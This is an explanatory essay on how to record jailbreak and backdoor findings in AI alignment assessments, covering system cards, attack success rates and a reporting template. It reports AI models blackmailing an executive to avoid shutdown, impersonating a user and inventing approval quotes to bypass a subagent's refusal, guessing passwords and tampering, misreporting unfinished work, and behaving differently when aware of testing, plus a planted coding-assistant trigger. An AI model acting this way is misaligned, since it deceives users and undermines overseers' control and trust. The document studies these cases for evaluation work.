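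Part of Carlsmith's answer is that the motives that matter most for safety should apply to actions rather than outcomes. An agent that is honest in this sense rejects any action it judges to be a lie, even if refusing to lie today means that it will tell five lies later. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world. Because the agent uses honesty to filter plans and doesn't search for the most honest action imaginable, oddities in its concept of honesty do less harm than oddities in a goal would.

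An agent's other goals can still lead it to harmful plans that a filter fails to exclude. Suppose an agent wants to make money and has a rule against breaking the law. It looks for the most profitable plan that the rule allows. If crime is profitable, the most profitable of these plans will tend to be criminal ones that the rule allows by mistake, and a wide enough search will find them. Carlsmith raises this problem, usually called the "nearest unblocked strategy", and concedes that his argument does not remove it. How serious it is depends on how many harmful plans the rule misses, how much better they serve the agent's goal, and how hard the agent searches.

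He also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict, so it is harder to be confident that they will stay safe in a new situation, particularly the first one in which a mistake could be disastrous. His argument gives no protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour during testing. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people, and whose motives nobody understands, to turn down chances to gain power. He would accept that risk only with earlier, weaker systems, to quickly reach a point where nobody has to take it.

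## Recording the finding in an alignment assessment

After the evaluator in the running case finishes the tests, someone has to record the result in an assessment of the model. AI companies publish their assessments as system cards, which are long reports, released with a new model, on what it can do, how well it resists attack and how it behaves. A jailbreak could go under security, where the natural response is to fix the vulnerability, or under alignment, where it counts towards a judgement about whether to trust the model.

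### Where assessors put jailbreaks

Google DeepMind sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, means harm. Rohin Shah and colleagues set out four kinds in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025):

- Misuse: a user gets the AI to cause harm that its developer did not intend.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
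- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

If a real attacker used the string from the running case, the harm would be misuse. That classification identifies who is to blame, but not what the string shows about the model. Misalignment differs from a mistake in that the model causes harm knowingly, and an evaluator can only determine that here by measuring whether the model still detects the harm when the string is present. A planted trigger is also hard to classify, because the person who intended the harm may be long gone by the time the model causes it, and the current user may not want it.

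The big developers' system cards report the results in separate chapters. The table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both cards came out in early September. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email.

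| Result | Anthropic's chapter | OpenAI's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Cyber | Robustness |
| Prompt injections | Agentic safety | Robustness |
| Plain harmful requests | Safeguards and harmlessness | Model safety |
| Getting round restrictions, deceiving users | Alignment assessment | Alignment |

Anthropic's later cards keep this arrangement. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) reports on jailbreaks under cyber evaluations, and the chapters covered in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) come in the same order. The introductions to these chapters list their contents but give no rule for deciding where a borderline failure belongs.

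Neither company fully separates the two subjects. Anthropic runs about 4,100 automated test sessions on each model and computes an overall score for "misaligned behavior", which covers both cooperating with human misuse and doing undesirable things unasked. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. It was more willing to help with misuse and to believe claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints. The overall score doesn't show whether the new model was more obedient or more wilful, so readers should look at the separate scores, which are also in the card.

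OpenAI covers instructions hidden in third-party content under robustness, but its alignment chapter includes a test in which an agent finds a simulated message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test is very close to a prompt injection, but the difference seems to be that nobody had asked the agent to engage with the board, so the agent's own initiative was part of the failure.

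Anthropic's audit mostly uses jailbreaks to find out what a malicious user could get from the model. It does not currently look for subtler changes in the model's behaviour after a jailbreak, a gap that Anthropic lists among the audit's blind spots. This is the most important gap for the running case, because an evaluator would need to see those changes to tell an obedient model from one with a goal of its own.

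### The grey zone between error and misalignment

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, instead places failures on a scale. The scale starts with ordinary errors, such as giving false information by accident. The middle is strategic misalignment, where a model exploits a loophole, conceals something or does harm because that advances an objective it was given or has learned. The far end is persistent malign objectives, which nobody has shown in a deployed model.

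CSIS places the worst current cases in a grey area between unintended harm and lasting harmful goals. In one of its examples, a model read fictional emails and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail may be a malign act even if the model has no lasting goal of escaping human control.

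Jailbreaks are hard to place on this scale because it ranks failures by the model's purpose, and in a jailbreak the purpose may be entirely the attacker's. A general breakdown would belong at the error end and a hidden goal at the opposite end, but simple obedience to an attacker has no obvious place. The blackmail case differs from a jailbreak because nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and from ordinary use because researchers had built a situation that encouraged it.

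### What an attack success rate measures

Many assessments report robustness as the share of attacks that succeed, but two papers from 2025 give reasons to distrust that number. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Tim Beyer and colleagues argued that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable automated judges create noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

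Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues when it warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks, and its own results support the warning. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had been trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with reasoning on | Older attacker succeeded | Newer attacker succeeded |
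|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looked more robust than the other model until the attacker improved. The models' values did not change between the columns, so neither rate can measure them.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also include replies from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any cybersecurity request that a filter flags as risky. All the newer attacker's successes against "Fable 5.1" were in replies from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An evaluator who used the 56.87% to judge Fable 5.1's character would be judging it by Opus 4.8's replies.

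### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The failures that give the most evidence about a model's values are often the least dramatic. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes its author's experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks. In one, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published experiment and then extend it. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. On such tasks, the models usually skipped the harder parts, which were also difficult to check automatically. When the author asked a model whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

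Nobody had searched for an input that would produce these omissions, and no user wanted them. They consistently made the work look better than it was, which suggests a goal. The post's author still doubts that the models had a coherent bad goal, and suspects a jumble of habits that scored well in training because the graders could not easily check the work. If that is right, the models learned what their training rewarded, and the fault lies in the reward.

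These models are now several generations old. On a set of training tasks that Anthropic used for all its recent models, its monitors caught Opus 4.6 clearly misreporting its own work in 0.59% of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%. The post's author had given a 70% chance that the problem would be much reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

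Anthropic's September card also describes agents bypassing restrictions during ordinary work inside the company. In one case, Fable 5.1 asked a subagent (a second copy under its direction) to post a code review, and the subagent refused because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted without further questions, although the user had written only "post". In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than any independent goal.

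A related behavior, guessing passwords, was far more common. Some of the training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built test tasks that didn't reward guessing. Every Claude model tested, including Mythos 5.1, guessed at credentials in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering.

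These failures are more direct evidence about values than the nonsense string is. No search produced them, so each one is stronger evidence. Obedience to an attacker can't explain them because there was no attacker. They also came from the kind of work that people give these models every day, so they better predict what the models will do next. The credential guessing comes closest to a value as defined here, because it is stable and competent and appears across many tasks. It suggests that the model gives too much weight to finishing and too little to whether it has permission.

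Each case is still open to doubt. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. A model that misreads what its user has allowed is making a mistake about permission, which could be a failure of capability. It is hard to believe that a misreading explains an invented quotation, but perhaps the model just invents things that users said. Anthropic also caught Fable 5.1 claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and classed this as erratic behaviour. An evaluator could check whether the model invents users' words more often when it needs approval than when nothing depends on them.

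In another investigation, Anthropic tested whether a mistaken belief explained a model's behavior. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked them. Its false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Anthropic also notes that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercise.

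Good results deserve at least as much suspicion as bad ones, because a model that notices a test may behave better during it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as saying that GPT-6 Astra's awareness was so high that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about alignment either way.

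### A record for one finding

CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help to develop common templates for reporting misaligned behaviour. A template for adversarial failures can be short. It needs seven entries of evidence and two of judgement:

- Access: which system the evaluator tested, with which filters, and whether its weights and internal activity were open to inspection.
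- Search budget: how much searching it took to find the input, and how rare such inputs are.
- Realism: how likely an ordinary user is to send the input.
- Harmless targets: whether the same search can reach equally improbable replies that do no harm.
- Internal process changed: what the input does to the model's recognition of harm and to its tendency to refuse.
- Persistence: whether the behaviour continues in other tasks and after the input has gone.
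- Likely source in deployment: who or what would present the input to the model in real use.
- Evidence of bad values: what the entries above suggest about the model's aims.
- Danger: how much harm the failure could do.

The table fills in the record with illustrative entries for the running case and a second case. In the second, someone has tampered with a coding assistant's training data so that the assistant adds a security hole whenever a request mentions a project called Larkfield.

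| Entry | Nonsense string in the running case | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat model alone, filters off; weights and activity open | Coding assistant as sold; the developer also has the training data and earlier versions |
| Search budget | 250,000 strings tried; none of 10,000 random strings works | No search; a customer reported the flawed code |
| Realism | Very low | High: an ordinary request with an ordinary name in it |
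| Harmless targets | The search reaches 46 of 50 | Not applicable, but 50 other project names have no effect |
| Internal process changed | Refusal signal collapses; harm signal barely moves | One feature responds to the name and to almost nothing else |
| Persistence | Ends with the conversation; no unrequested harm in 40 other tasks | Returns whenever the name does, even after more safety training |
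| Likely source in deployment | An attacker who has the string | The person who planted the name, or a customer who uses it innocently |
| Evidence of bad values | Weak | Strong for a learned harmful response to one cue; weak for any wider goal |
| Danger | High without filters: the instructions are correct | High: the flaws go into working software |

In the running case, the 46 harmless targets are the strongest evidence against reading the string as a sign of bad values. The entry on internal process doesn't show whether the string disabled a working safeguard or whether the model's recognition of harm never controlled its actions. If nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish these possibilities, the evaluator should record that and keep "weak" as a provisional judgement.

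The trigger gets a more serious entry under values because the model has learned to sabotage code competently on cue, for customers who want sound code, although the purpose came from whoever tampered with the data. The behaviour is tied to one name, so the record gives no reason to expect sabotage elsewhere, but the developer does have reason to look for other triggers from the same source.

Assessing a jailbreak's danger separately from what it shows about the model's values prevents a common mistake, which is to treat a jailbreak as harmless because it reveals nothing about the model's aims. Anthropic describes a case where that would have been wrong. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help attack software with known weaknesses. They split the job into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and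 in four sessions they obtained a working attack with help from a less capable model. Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall objective, so its answers are no evidence that it was willing to help an attacker, but the attacks still worked.

The opposite combination also occurs. When Fable 5.1 impersonated its user to get the review posted, a safeguard blocked the command. The attempt posed little danger on that occasion, but it is better evidence about the model's values than any number of failures triggered by nonsense strings.

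The two judgements also change for different reasons. To judge danger, an evaluator can use Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks, which has much the same three measures as the Frontier Model Forum's proposal and adds a fourth, how easily an attacker could find the method. A new filter that catches the twenty tokens lowers the danger without changing the evidence about values. Greater model capability raises the danger, again without changing that evidence. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A string that gets weapon instructions out of such a model is far more dangerous than one that does the same to a small model from 2023, even if both strings work by suppressing the same refusal.
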